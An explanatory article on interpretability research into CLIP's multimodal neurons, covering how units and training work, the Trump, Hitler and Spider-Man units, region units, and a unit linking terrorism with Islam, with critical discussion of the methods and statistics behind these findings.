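# Finding Which Concepts Are Linked Inside Multimodal Neural Networks

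## Units, activations and models trained on captioned images

A multimodal neural network is a machine-learning model that processes more than one kind of data, most often images and text. Developers train such networks on very large collections of online pictures and the words that accompany them, and the networks learn to associate concepts that occur together. Some of these associations are ordinary, such as a spider with Spider-Man. Others are harmful, and in March 2021 OpenAI reported that one of its image networks contained a "Middle East" unit associated with terrorism. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, look for such associations by recording which inputs activate which internal parts of a network. For models trained on images with text, this work began with CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI announced in January 2021. OpenAI introduced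 its findings with the example of a single unit that responded to a picture of a spider, an image of the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man.

### Units, layers and activations

A neural network consists of layers of many small computing elements called units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight set during training, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation for that input. A very common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

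*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through a toy layer of three units. The previous layer supplies the activations 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first unit has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The third unit has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is −3.018, which ReLU sets to 0, so the unit contributes nothing to the next layer. Researchers therefore describe a unit as responding to an input or staying silent. A unit whose activation is at or near zero for most photographs but rises for photographs of snow is a candidate snow unit.

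In a convolutional network, a unit applies the same weights at every position in the image, producing a grid of numbers that shows roughly where in the image it responded. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call this grid a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in it. Most of the work on CLIP uses "neuron" for the whole grid.

### How CLIP learns from captions

Before CLIP, image networks were usually trained on pictures with category labels. ImageNet, the standard collection, has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, and a network trained on it can only assign images to those classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) replaced the labels with captions in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet, and OpenAI has not published the collection.

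CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers of the same length, between 512 and 1,024 depending on the version. This list is the input's embedding, and one can treat it as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two such arrows point the same way:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the arrows. The value runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction).

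Training is a matching exercise. Radford and colleagues fed the networks batches of 32,768 pairs and computed the cosine similarity of every image in the batch with every caption in it, about 1.07 billion values. Only 32,768 of these belong to true pairs. The training procedure adjusts the weights so that the similarities of true pairs rise and all the others fall. For image i, with embedding Iᵢ and true caption Tᵢ, the penalty is

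−log [ exp(s · cos(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(Iᵢ, Tⱼ)) ]

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true caption, so the penalty shrinks as that probability nears 1. A mirror-image penalty applies to each caption across all the images, and the final figure averages the two. The multiplier s is itself learned, with a cap at 100.

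Any regularity that helps the model distinguish the right caption from 32,767 wrong ones lowers the penalty, and the training procedure doesn't specify which concepts to learn or exclude. If photographs of a certain hat often come with a certain politician's name, training tends to move the embedding of the hat towards the embedding of the name, whether or not anyone would want that association in a finished product.

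The same model can sort images into categories that a user chooses. The user writes one caption per category, such as "A photo of a dog.", and the model picks the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the categories. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images it was trained on.

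Small differences in cosine similarity can become large differences in probability. Suppose a photograph has cosine similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 with three captions. The model multiplies them by 100, giving 30, 25 and 20, and applies the softmax function, which raises the number e to each value and divides by the total. The resulting probabilities depend only on the gaps between the values, so they are in the ratio 1 to e⁻⁵ to e⁻¹⁰, or 1 to 0.0067 to 0.000045, which gives about 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. A difference of 0.05, on a scale that runs from −1 to 1, makes the first caption about 150 times as probable as the second.

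OpenAI's published code, *CLIP*, includes a sample picture that the model scores at 99.28% for "a diagram", 0.42% for "a dog" and 0.30% for "a cat". These percentages imply a gap in similarity of only about 0.055 between "a diagram" and "a dog". They also depend on which captions the user offers. If "a diagram" is removed from the list, the same picture scores 58% for "a dog". A CLIP probability quoted as evidence of bias therefore needs the full list of captions with it.

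### Three meanings of "linked"

Researchers who write that a network links two concepts may mean any of three things.

They may mean a *shared response*: one unit activates for both concepts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, show a unit in an image classifier called GoogLeNet that activates on horses and also on dogs. (Later methods look for the same thing in combinations of units, since a network may spread one concept over many of them.)

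They may mean *closeness*, where the embeddings of the two concepts have a high cosine similarity, or a higher one than some comparison pair. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that "nurse" was closer to "woman" than to "man" among vectors that a program had learned from news articles. This difference suggests a bias, but they point out that being close to "woman" is not in itself a bias, since "nurse" is also fairly close to "man" and all three words refer to humans.

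A link between two concepts may also be *causal*, meaning that changing the network's representation of one concept changes its output about the other. Feucht and Bau describe an example from a network that classifies scenes. When the experimenters zeroed a single unit that corresponded to snow, the network's accuracy on the category "ski resort" dropped by 9 to 10%.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. If two embeddings each have 100 equal nonzero entries and overlap in exactly one, the two concepts have a shared response, but the cosine similarity of their embeddings is only 0.01. Two other embeddings may lie close together because of small overlaps in hundreds of entries, none large enough to notice when inspecting single units.

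Neither measurement involves the output. Removing a unit that activates for two concepts may make no difference to the output, because later layers give the unit weights near zero or because other units carry the same information. *Network Dissection* has drawn this objection. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that matching a unit to a concept leaves open whether removing the unit would affect how the network handles that concept. Two concepts can also be causally linked without a shared response. A unit that activates only for beaches can lower the score for "ski resort" through a negative weight, even though it doesn't activate for pictures of ski resorts.

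Finding a unit that activates for both a religion and scenes of violence establishes a shared response. The central difficulty for questions of bias is that testing whether the model therefore treats a photograph of a worshipper differently requires a separate experiment.

### What researchers knew by 2020

Neuroscientists looked for shared responses in single cells long before anyone looked for them in CLIP. The idea that one brain cell, or a small group, might stand for one familiar person dates from the 1960s, when Jerome Lettvin called it the "grandmother cell". *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reported the first strong evidence. The researchers worked with eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to find the source of their seizures. In a first session, each patient looked at about 94 pictures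 of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different versions of each picture that had set off a response.

Of the 993 recorded units (343 single cells and 650 signals that mixed several cells), 132 responded to at least one picture. Fifty-one of these responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. Eight responded to a person or object and also to the written name. The most famous, a cell in one patient's hippocampus, fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and the letters of her name. It also fired for pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not for pictures of other people dressed as Catwoman.

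These recordings already showed links between different things. One signal responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, and the patient had mistaken the temple for the Opera House. According to a later review, *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, a cell known as the Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a report of another cell that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

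Quian Quiroga and colleagues declined to conclude that one cell codes for one person. Some of their cells responded to more than one individual, and in sessions of about half an hour they could test only a tiny fraction of the things a cell might respond to. If a handful of pictures was enough to find a cell that fired for Jennifer Aniston, the cell probably also fired for things that nobody had shown the patient. The same reasoning applies to any network unit that researchers test with a limited set of images.

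Researchers disagree about how far the comparison between brains and networks holds. Feucht calls it "a little bit weird" to liken CLIP's units to Halle Berry cells, which are themselves contentious, and says that Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 study, has come to doubt that line of work. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence for the comparison. It compared brain scans with the internal representations of many networks and found that, as a group, networks trained on several kinds of data matched the hippocampus better than those trained on images alone or text alone. But the scans came from five people looking at 50 images, and the difference between CLIP and an ordinary image classifier was not statistically significant.

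*Network Dissection* measured how closely individual units in artificial networks match human concepts. Bau and colleagues assembled images in which people had marked, usually pixel by pixel, the regions showing each of more than 1,000 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% across all images. They scored the unit against each concept by dividing the area where its regions and the human markings overlapped by the area that either covered (intersection over union). A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04.

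That threshold is lenient, since a unit passes if its regions overlap the labelled ones in as little as 4% of their combined area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* observes that even the best examples shown reach only about 30%. Still, the labels made sense to people in many cases. For the last convolutional layer of a network that classifies places, raters judged 71% of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91% of human-written labels. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

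The most telling experiment in that study was a rotation. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units of this last layer and replaced them with 256 random mixtures of themselves, in such a way that no information was lost and the rest of the network could, with a matching correction, compute exactly the same answers. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. So the original units were special: training had lined up concepts with individual units far more often than chance would. But a rotation of this kind also leaves every cosine similarity between two images' activations in that layer unchanged. Closeness and behaviour stayed exactly as they were while most of the detectors vanished, which is about as clean a demonstration as one could ask for that the three meanings of "linked" can come apart. (The fifth of the detectors that survived is a warning about the threshold, since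 even arbitrary mixtures of units can pass it.)

Bau and colleagues also found that the training task affected which detectors appeared. Networks trained to recognize places, which contain many objects, developed more detectors than networks trained to recognize single objects. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures developed almost no colour detectors. They proposed that units come to represent the concepts that the training task requires. However, their method could find only labelled concepts, and none of its six categories covered named people, emotions or religions.

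Meanwhile, research on text had shown how strongly the closeness of word vectors can reflect social associations. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied a version of word2vec, a method that gives each word a vector based on the words that appear near it, trained on Google News articles. They subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and measured how far each occupation lay along the resulting direction. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at one end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher" were near the other. These positions correlated moderately (0.51) with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was. They also used a program to generate 150 analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y". At least five of ten raters judged 72 of these appropriate and 29 stereotyped, including "she is to nurse as he is to surgeon".

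Writers mention what they find unusual, so the phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent in print than "female nurse". The vector for "nurse" still lay nearer to the female side, a result that counting words would not have produced. The evidence for harm was weaker. Bolukbasi and colleagues described how a search engine using such vectors might rank John's web page above Mary's in a search for computer scientists, but that example was hypothetical, and they measured only how close the vectors were.

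CLIP brought these lines of work together by placing images and text in one space and learning from whatever people write under pictures. VirTex and ICMLM had already learned from captions, but with a far smaller collection. If units come to represent what the training task requires, switching from category labels to captions should matter a great deal. Predicting a label such as "ski resort" requires detecting snow and mountains, whereas captions also mention celebrities, brands, moods, religions and politicians. In early 2021, it was still an open question what the units of a vision model trained on such captions would look like.

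## The Donald Trump neuron: how it was found and measured in 2021

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), published by a team at OpenAI two months after the company announced CLIP, catalogues what CLIP's units respond to. It describes units for seasons, brands, colours, comic-book heroes, politicians and historical figures. Of the units for people, the team most closely examined one that responds to Donald Trump.

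Goh and colleagues measured units in CLIP's image network, mainly in its last convolutional layer. A final pooling step combines this layer's activations into the image's embedding. In RN50x4, the mid-sized version that they studied most, the layer has 2,560 units. When they write that a unit responds to the word "spider", they mean that it responds to a picture of the written word. CLIP's text network plays no part in that response.

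### Real images and written words

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to collect its *dataset examples*, the images in a large collection that activate it most strongly. A program runs every image through the network and ranks them by the unit's activation, and a researcher looks at the top of the list. Michael Petrov built a tool that does this for CLIP, and he and Gabriel Goh came across the Spider-Man unit while looking through its output.

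Dataset examples have the advantage of being real pictures, but each picture yields a single number, and you can't tell from that number which part of the picture produced it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem in *Curve Detectors* with a unit in an image classifier. Tests showed that the unit responded to curves of a particular orientation. Many of the images that activated it most strongly showed clocks, whose rims contain such curves, so an observer might have taken it for a clock unit from those images alone.

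CLIP had learned to recognize written words, as its developer Alec Radford first noticed, and this allowed a second kind of evidence. The team drew English words as pictures, fed them to the image network and listed the words that activated each unit most. A picture of a word contains no face, hat or flag, so if a unit responds both to photographs of a man and to his written name, his appearance can't explain all of its responses. Spelling might still explain the response to his name, since a few CLIP units respond to strings of letters. One of them detects "-ing", and its activation falls roughly in step with the number of letters one would have to change to get that ending.

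Goh and colleagues compared the Spider-Man unit with a unit from Inception v1, an older classifier also known as GoogLeNet. That unit responds to people's faces but barely reacts to drawings of faces or to text.

### Images made to order

Dataset examples can show only what the collection contains, so *feature visualization* generates a new image that strongly activates the unit. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the procedure, which starts from random noise. A program calculates how a slight change to each pixel would change the unit's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times.

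Without further constraints, optimizing an image to activate a unit produces fine, meaningless patterns that activate it strongly but never occur in photographs. One remedy is to penalize sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, which discourages patterns that activate the unit only in one exact position.

Feature visualization is meant to separate what activates a unit from what merely accompanies its activation. Cammarata and colleagues applied it to their supposed clock unit and got curves every time, even when they pushed the program towards different kinds of image. This is causal evidence of a sort, since the curves raise the unit's activation, but it doesn't show how the unit affects the model's output.

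An optimized image may also show only one of the things a unit responds to. Olah and his co-authors describe a unit whose image contained two eyes and some downward curves, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimized several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. The dataset examples fit this pattern, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* found that optimized images helped people predict a unit's behaviour no more than dataset examples did.

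CLIP made the problem of partial views worse. A single unit might respond to a face, a slogan and a logo, and ordinary feature visualization would either draw just one of them or jumble them together. Goh's answer was *faceted feature visualization*, which steers the image towards a theme that the researcher picks, such as faces, text, logos or architecture. The program looks for the image x that maximizes

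f(g(x)) + w · (g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g represents the lower layers of the network, up to some intermediate layer, and g(x) is the list of that layer's activations for the image x. The function f represents the layers from there to the chosen unit, so f(g(x)) is the unit's activation. Maximizing the first term alone would be ordinary feature visualization.

The second term supplies the theme. The researchers collect images on the theme and train a simple classifier to tell them from ordinary photographs, using only the network's lower-layer activations. The list w holds the classifier's learned weights, and a large positive weight marks an activation typical of the theme. For each lower-layer activation, the gradient ∇f(g(x)) lists how much the chosen unit's activation would change if that lower-layer activation rose slightly. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the dot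 multiplies the result by w in the same way and adds up the products.

An example with invented numbers shows why the gradient is included. Suppose the theme is text, and two intermediate activations, A for letter strokes and B for ruled borders, are typical of it, each with weight 1. The chosen unit depends on A (gradient 0.5) but not on B (gradient 0). If A and B are both 4, the second term is 4 × 0.5 + 4 × 0 = 2, and filling the image with borders until B reaches 10 leaves it at 2. With the simpler w · g(x), the same change would raise the term from 8 to 14, so the program would cover the picture with borders that have nothing to do with the unit. Goh and colleagues tried the simpler version, found its images much worse, and believe that the gradient acts as this kind of filter.

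The researcher picks the theme of a faceted image, such as faces or text, so the image shows what a unit responds to within that theme. It can't show how often that theme activates the unit in practice.

### How many units made sense

The team used dataset examples, word pictures and feature visualizations to examine units from four CLIP models and group them into families. They also classified a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76% interpretable, meaning they could say what the unit responds to, and 18% polysemantic, meaning the unit responds to several recognizable concepts that seem unrelated. They could not explain the remaining 6%.

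These figures correspond to 38, 9 and 3 of the 50 units. Goh and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88% for the interpretable share. The count of unexplained units is compatible with a true share between about 1% and 17%.

The subjectivity of the CLIP audit is probably a bigger worry than sampling error. Anyone can recompute the scores in *Network Dissection*, but the audit depended on the team's judgement of what makes sense, and people are good at finding a theme in a set of pictures. The 76% figure would be more informative if the team had judged random mixtures of units the same way. Goh and colleagues report only their impression that single units were easier to interpret than random mixtures. There is some reason to want a measured comparison, since *Feature Visualization* had reported that random mixtures often look interpretable too, though less often than single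 units.

OpenAI released the weights of RN50x4 and put dataset examples and feature visualizations for every unit of the model into Microscope, its public catalogue of network units, so outsiders can look for themselves.

### Labelling images without seeing the activation

A page full of Trump photographs shows only the images that activate the unit most strongly. Its moderate activations might come from politicians in general or from red ties, so the page alone doesn't establish that the unit specifically detects Trump.

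To cover the neuron's whole range of activations, the team borrowed a method from *Curve Detectors*. They divided the range into bands of equal width and drew the same number of images at random from each band. Strong activations are rare, so the program had to go through millions of images to fill the top bands. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron, and the team calculated each category's share of the images in each band. They called the resulting chart a conditional probability plot because it estimates the probability of a category given the level of activation.

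Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images for three CLIP units, about 650 of them for the Trump unit. He had also done the labelling for the earlier study, sorting more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated pictures. After hundreds of curves he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was in the picture.

Hiding the activation stops the labeller from adjusting a doubtful label to fit it, but it doesn't hide the hypothesis. Cammarata knew which unit he was working on and chose his categories with its supposed meaning in mind, and anyone labelling a clear photograph of Trump could guess that its activation was high. This hardly matters when deciding whether an image shows Trump, but it matters more for looser categories, where a second labeller might have drawn the boundaries differently.

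The team expressed activations in standard deviations from zero, because the raw numbers have an arbitrary scale. CLIP's activations have much thicker tails than a bell curve, so they include values of 30 standard deviations, which a bell curve would practically never produce.

Above that level, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. They included photographs in many settings, as well as caricatures and effigies in many materials. The unit also responded to his political messages and symbols, such as the words "The Wall" and "Make America Great Again" hats. It responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, including Mike Pence, his vice-president, and Steve Bannon, his former strategist.

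So one unit activates for both a politician and a campaign hat. This doesn't establish whether the hat changes what CLIP outputs about the person wearing it.

### Why the study needed two kinds of plot

The figure of 90% is easy to misread as a measure of how weakly the unit responds to everything else. Consider an invented collection of 1,000,000 images and an invented politician with a well-known campaign hat. A unit passes some high threshold for the following numbers of images:

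| What the image shows | Images | Images that pass the threshold | Share of all images that pass | Chance that such an image passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The politician | 1,000 | 600 | 93.8% | 60% |
| The hat alone | 500 | 10 | 1.6% | 2% |
| Neither | 998,500 | 30 | 4.7% | 0.003% |

A picture of the hat is about 670 times as likely to pass the threshold as a picture showing neither the hat nor the politician. This is hard to see from the 640 images that pass, because almost all of them show the politician, while ten show the hat and thirty show neither. Even a careful observer might dismiss the hats as noise. Thirty pictures of neither pass only because there are nearly a million of them to start with.

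The two percentages for the hat answer different questions, and Bayes' rule connects them:

P(hat | passes) = P(passes | hat) × P(hat) / P(passes) = 0.02 × 0.0005 / 0.00064 ≈ 0.016

When a concept is rare in the collection, P(hat) is tiny, which lowers the left-hand side however strong the association is. The conditional probability plot estimates the left-hand side, so it shows how pure the unit's responses are at each level (its precision). It can't show how many hats the unit misses (its recall), because the missed hats are hard to see among the vast number of images with activations near zero. In the example, 490 of the 500 hats have activations near zero.

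For this reason Goh and colleagues drew a second plot for the Trump unit, which shows how strongly the unit responds to images of a given category. Random sampling would find too few images of rare categories. At the invented rate of 500 hat pictures per million images, a random sample of 650 would contain on average a third of one hat picture. So the team took images of each category from a popular search engine, and accepted the risk that its top results differ from CLIP's training images.

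Anyone looking for bias should usually ask the second question. People who wear the hat, or who belong to a small religious group, want to know what the model does with pictures like theirs, and such pictures may make up almost none of a unit's top images simply because they are rare. But a ratio of 670 can also mislead, because 98% of the hats in the example don't reach the threshold.

### Public figures at a microphone

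The categories in the second plot are people. The team searched Google Images for each of eleven public figures with the phrase "giving a speech at a microphone", removed by hand the photographs that did not show the person's face clearly, and recorded the unit's median activation for each person. Searching for the same scene each time makes it less likely that stages and microphones account for the differences.

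The chart runs from Trump, Pence and Bannon at one end, through Hillary Clinton, Ted Cruz and Barack Obama, to Martin Luther King Jr and Nelson Mandela at the other, with Hitler, Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos in between. Goh and colleagues thought the unit's response tracked an informal sense of how closely each person is associated with Trump. They suggest thinking of a person unit as a landscape of associations in which the person is just the highest peak.

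That is a fair description of the chart, but the photographs don't establish why the unit responds to pictures of Pence. A picture of Pence at a microphone may well include a campaign sign, or Trump himself a few feet away, and the team removed pictures with unclear faces but not those with revealing backgrounds. The unit could be responding to the signs, which would be another instance of its link between Trump and his slogans, or to Pence's face, which would show a link between the two men. Cropping the photographs to the face would have helped distinguish these explanations.

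Goh and colleagues stress that the great majority of the people CLIP can recognize have no unit of their own. The network represents them by combinations of units, often related ones, and the Trump unit contributes to the combination for Pence. Its weak response to Pence therefore seems to be part of how CLIP identifies him, rather than spillover.

### The same unit in every model

Which people have their own unit varies from one CLIP model to the next, apparently by chance. Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found one in every CLIP model they examined. They suspect that a person is more likely to have a unit the more often they appear in the training data and the more strongly people react to them. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, when Trump was president. The team thinks that data collected in 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton unit as well. Some units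 did respond weakly to her, but all of them responded more strongly to something else.

Three years later Chris Olah, who had since co-founded the AI company Anthropic, repeated the finding on a podcast, and the press picked it up. The Daily Dot's *AI scientists found models are independently developing ‘Trump neurons’* (2024) reported that he couldn't say exactly why the neuron always appears, but guessed that the cause was heavy media coverage of Trump during the training period.

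The word "independently" in that headline needs qualification. The models differ in size and were trained separately, so a unit that appears in all of them isn't an accident of one training run. But they are a handful of related models from one company, trained on the same kind of captioned web images from the same period. Finding the unit in all of them is good evidence that such data tend to produce a Trump unit, and much weaker evidence about networks trained on other data or on pictures from another decade.

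### Hitler, Jesus and Spider-Man

Other person units respond to the same mixture of a face, a name and associated things. One responds to Hitler's face and body, Nazi party symbols and historical documents, and also to more loosely related things such as German food. Its feature visualization shows swastikas and what looks like a Nazi salute. Another responds to paintings of Jesus, his written name, crosses and crowns of thorns, and its feature visualization shows him as a baby in Mary's arms. The Spider-Man unit responds to Peter Parker and to heroes and villains from half a century of comics and films. A unit for Barack Obama also responds, more weakly, to Michelle Obama.

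Some of these links are close to definitions, since a crown of thorns identifies Jesus in a painting as few other objects could. By contrast, Goh and colleagues describe German food as only loosely related to Hitler. The two are presumably linked because both appear with Germany in captions, without any caption writer having to connect them. A plate of sausages and a Nazi rally still activate the same neuron, though by different amounts.

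Several people who committed crimes against humanity have their own units. They are famous, so anyone captioning their picture will almost certainly name them. A unit for Hitler may also help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that condemns it. Goh and colleagues suggest a similar role for a different unit, which responds to hate speech and sexual content.

### Negative responses and what reaches the next layer

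While labelling the Trump images, Cammarata noticed that pictures about black and gay rights often had strongly negative values. Musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, and video games such as Fortnite, also produced some of the strongest negative responses.

The black and gay rights category had only four pictures, so the team also searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the first ten results for each, without looking at their activations beforehand. These twenty images reliably gave activations between about −3 and −6 standard deviations. Easily recognized symbols, such as rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr, gave −4 or lower. More general images were nearer to −3, and a picture of several black teenagers with raised fists gave −2.5.

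Choosing the twenty images blind was good practice, but the sample was still small and the check lacked a comparison. Searches for "workers' rights" or "football crowd" would have helped show whether the neuron was responding to the subject of rights, or whether protest crowds and bright banners give similar values whatever their cause. The microphone comparison helps a little, because King falls near the opposite end from Trump in pictures that show a man speaking and not a march. Goh and colleagues think that units in general tend to respond most negatively to things that could be seen, very abstractly, as their opposites, but Fortnite, which this neuron responds to negatively, is hard to see as the opposite of Donald Trump.

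The negative values also call for caution because they are sums from before ReLU. The team plotted these sums on the recommendation of *Curve Detectors*, because they show how close a silent unit is to responding. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) explains that in CLIP models built on ResNet, the pooling step that forms the embedding uses the values after ReLU. A sum of −6 for a rainbow flag and a sum of −0.1 for a bowl of soup therefore both reach the pooling step as 0, so the later part of the network cannot use this unit to tell them apart.

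The negative values can still affect the output when an image also contains something that contributes positively. Suppose that a photograph of Trump contributes +12 to the sum at some position in the image, and a rainbow flag beside him contributes −4. If the contributions add up, the unit passes on 8 instead of 12, whereas the flag on its own would have given 0. ReLU acts separately on each position in the grid, so a flag in a far corner might not affect the position where Trump appears, and an image with a negative average can still have a positive value somewhere. The team did not test such combined images, though doing so with a few dozen pictures would have taken little work.

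Information about a rainbow flag also reaches the embedding through other units in the last layer. The signals from earlier layers that push the Trump unit below zero feed these units too, and some of them respond positively. Goh and colleagues found one that responds to the Pride flag, rainbows and pictures of the word "LGBT".

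## Religion, region and emotion: what other CLIP neurons linked together

The Pride flag unit is one of several CLIP units that respond to traits people are discriminated against for. Goh and colleagues also found units related to age, gender, religion, disability, mental health and pregnancy, and one for parenthood, which responds to children, toys, children's drawings and pictures of the words "mom" and "dad". They considered such units a warning sign for bias, but stressed that having one doesn't make a network prejudiced. Such a unit can also point to a bias few people would think to look for, and their example was a model that treats parents differently when a child's drawing hangs in the background.

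### Units for places

CLIP represents ethnicity mainly through units for regions of the world. A typical region unit responds to the names of countries and cities, local architecture, wildlife, distinctive clothing, prominent public figures and the faces of the region's most common ethnicity. It also responds to its region on an unlabeled world map, most strongly around distinctive coastlines such as the Gulf of Guinea.

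A region neuron also responds to the region's own script, if it has one. CLIP recognizes whether writing is Arabic, Chinese or Japanese, but Goh and colleagues found no case in which it linked a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. An Arabic shop sign would therefore activate a region neuron whatever the shop sells.

Region units cover areas ranging from the Northern Hemisphere to the US West Coast. The Northern Hemisphere unit responds to bears, moose, conifers and the top third of a world map. To estimate how many region units there are, the team looked at the five English words that activated each unit most strongly when rendered as images. In RN50x4, all five words were geographic for 64 of the 2,560 units (2.5%). Including units whose words only hint at a place, such as "hockey" for Canada, raises the estimate to about 4%, or up to 8% on a looser definition.

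About 4% of the 2,560 units, or roughly 100, are region units. About 4% of those, or four units, cover Africa, which has about 20% of the world's land and 15% of its people. Goh and colleagues had feared that a single unit would cover the whole continent, and were struck that RN50x4 has units for three different parts of it. Some Western countries have their own unit.

Many other units respond to a region as well as to their main concept. An entrepreneurship unit responds to California on a map, a unit for cold to the Arctic, an immigration unit to Latin America, and a terrorism unit to the Middle East. A weak response to part of one map could be an accident, so the team recommends checking that the unit responds to the same region on several maps and to the names of places there.

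### Flags at the top, faces in the middle

Nick Cammarata labelled more than 400 images for one of the three Africa units, using the same blind method as for the Trump unit. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national markers, such as maps, television networks, mobile phone companies and web address endings. At medium activations, the images were mostly about ethnicity. This was the first unit the team had studied closely whose subject changed between strong and medium activations.

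(Goh and colleagues call it the East Africa unit, but they also report that it responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", and Ghana is in West Africa. The name may be a slip. The finding about flags and faces doesn't depend on it.)

The team's explanation is that flags are rare but strong evidence of where a picture comes from, whereas pictures of people are common but each gives only a little evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 of a million images come from the region. The region's flags appear in 200 of these and in 20 of the others. People who look typical of the region appear in 5,000 of its images and in 49,500 of the others. A picture with the flag then has a 91% chance of coming from the region (200 of 220), while a picture with such a person has a 9% chance (5,000 of 54,500). A unit that tracks this evidence should respond far more strongly to the flag, but there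 are about 250 pictures of such people for every picture of the flag.

Most of the pictures that activate the unit would show people, and the unit would be responding to their appearance. A researcher who looked only at the hundred strongest images would see flags and maps, and would probably record the unit as a harmless detector of national symbols. The strongest inputs can therefore differ from what a unit usually responds to, and the usual responses may matter more for questions of bias. A search for harmful links has to include dataset examples that activate the unit less strongly.

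This unit also had negative activations for the British flag, the Tesla logo and people of non-African descent, and many of its most negative activations were for military vehicles and handguns. Goh and colleagues suggest that the negative activations for weapons might reflect Ghana's good rating on the Global Peace Index, but they did not test this.

The labelling also depended on what the team knew. A feature visualization for the South African unit contained the word "Imbewu", the name of a South African television drama, which they had to look up. They suspected that the three Africa units differ in interesting ways, but felt they lacked the cultural knowledge to see how.

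### Terrorism and Islam

One CLIP unit responds to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack", "Horror" and "Afraid", and also to pictures of the words "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". Goh and colleagues' examples are all words, so they don't show how the unit responds to a photograph of a mosque or of a woman in a headscarf.

OpenAI's announcement describes unit 1895 as a "Middle East" unit associated with terrorism, while the paper describes a terrorism unit that responds to the Middle East. These are probably two descriptions of the same unit. Responding to both concepts doesn't make either one primary, so neither description is more correct. But the paper's version sounds like a detector with a flaw, while the announcement's sounds like a statement about the region.

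Goh and colleagues also tested whether the link appeared only because they had looked at a single unit. They rendered each word as an image, used the activations it produced as the word's vector, and compared the vectors by cosine similarity. Among words that don't contain "terror", "Muslims" was the closest to "Terrorist", with a similarity of 0.52.

Before comparing the vectors, they subtracted the average vector of 10,000 English words. Every picture in the test shows black letters on a white background, which activates the same units each time. Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a similarity of about 0.98, mostly because of this shared appearance.

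To see how little 0.98 means, write each vector as the average m plus a part that is particular to the word. Assume for simplicity that the particular parts are at right angles to m and that each is r times as long as m. If c is the cosine similarity of the two particular parts, the similarity of the full vectors is

cos = (1 + r²c) / (1 + r²)

With r = 0.21 and c = 0.52, this gives 0.98, so the two published figures are consistent if the part that distinguishes one word from another is about a fifth as long as the part all the pictures share. The fit is only rough because the figures are for slightly different pairs of words. Two words whose distinguishing parts are unrelated (c = 0) would score 0.96, and two whose distinguishing parts are exactly opposite (c = −1) would still score 0.92. With this r, all scores fall between 0.92 and 1, and subtracting m spreads them out from −1 to 1.

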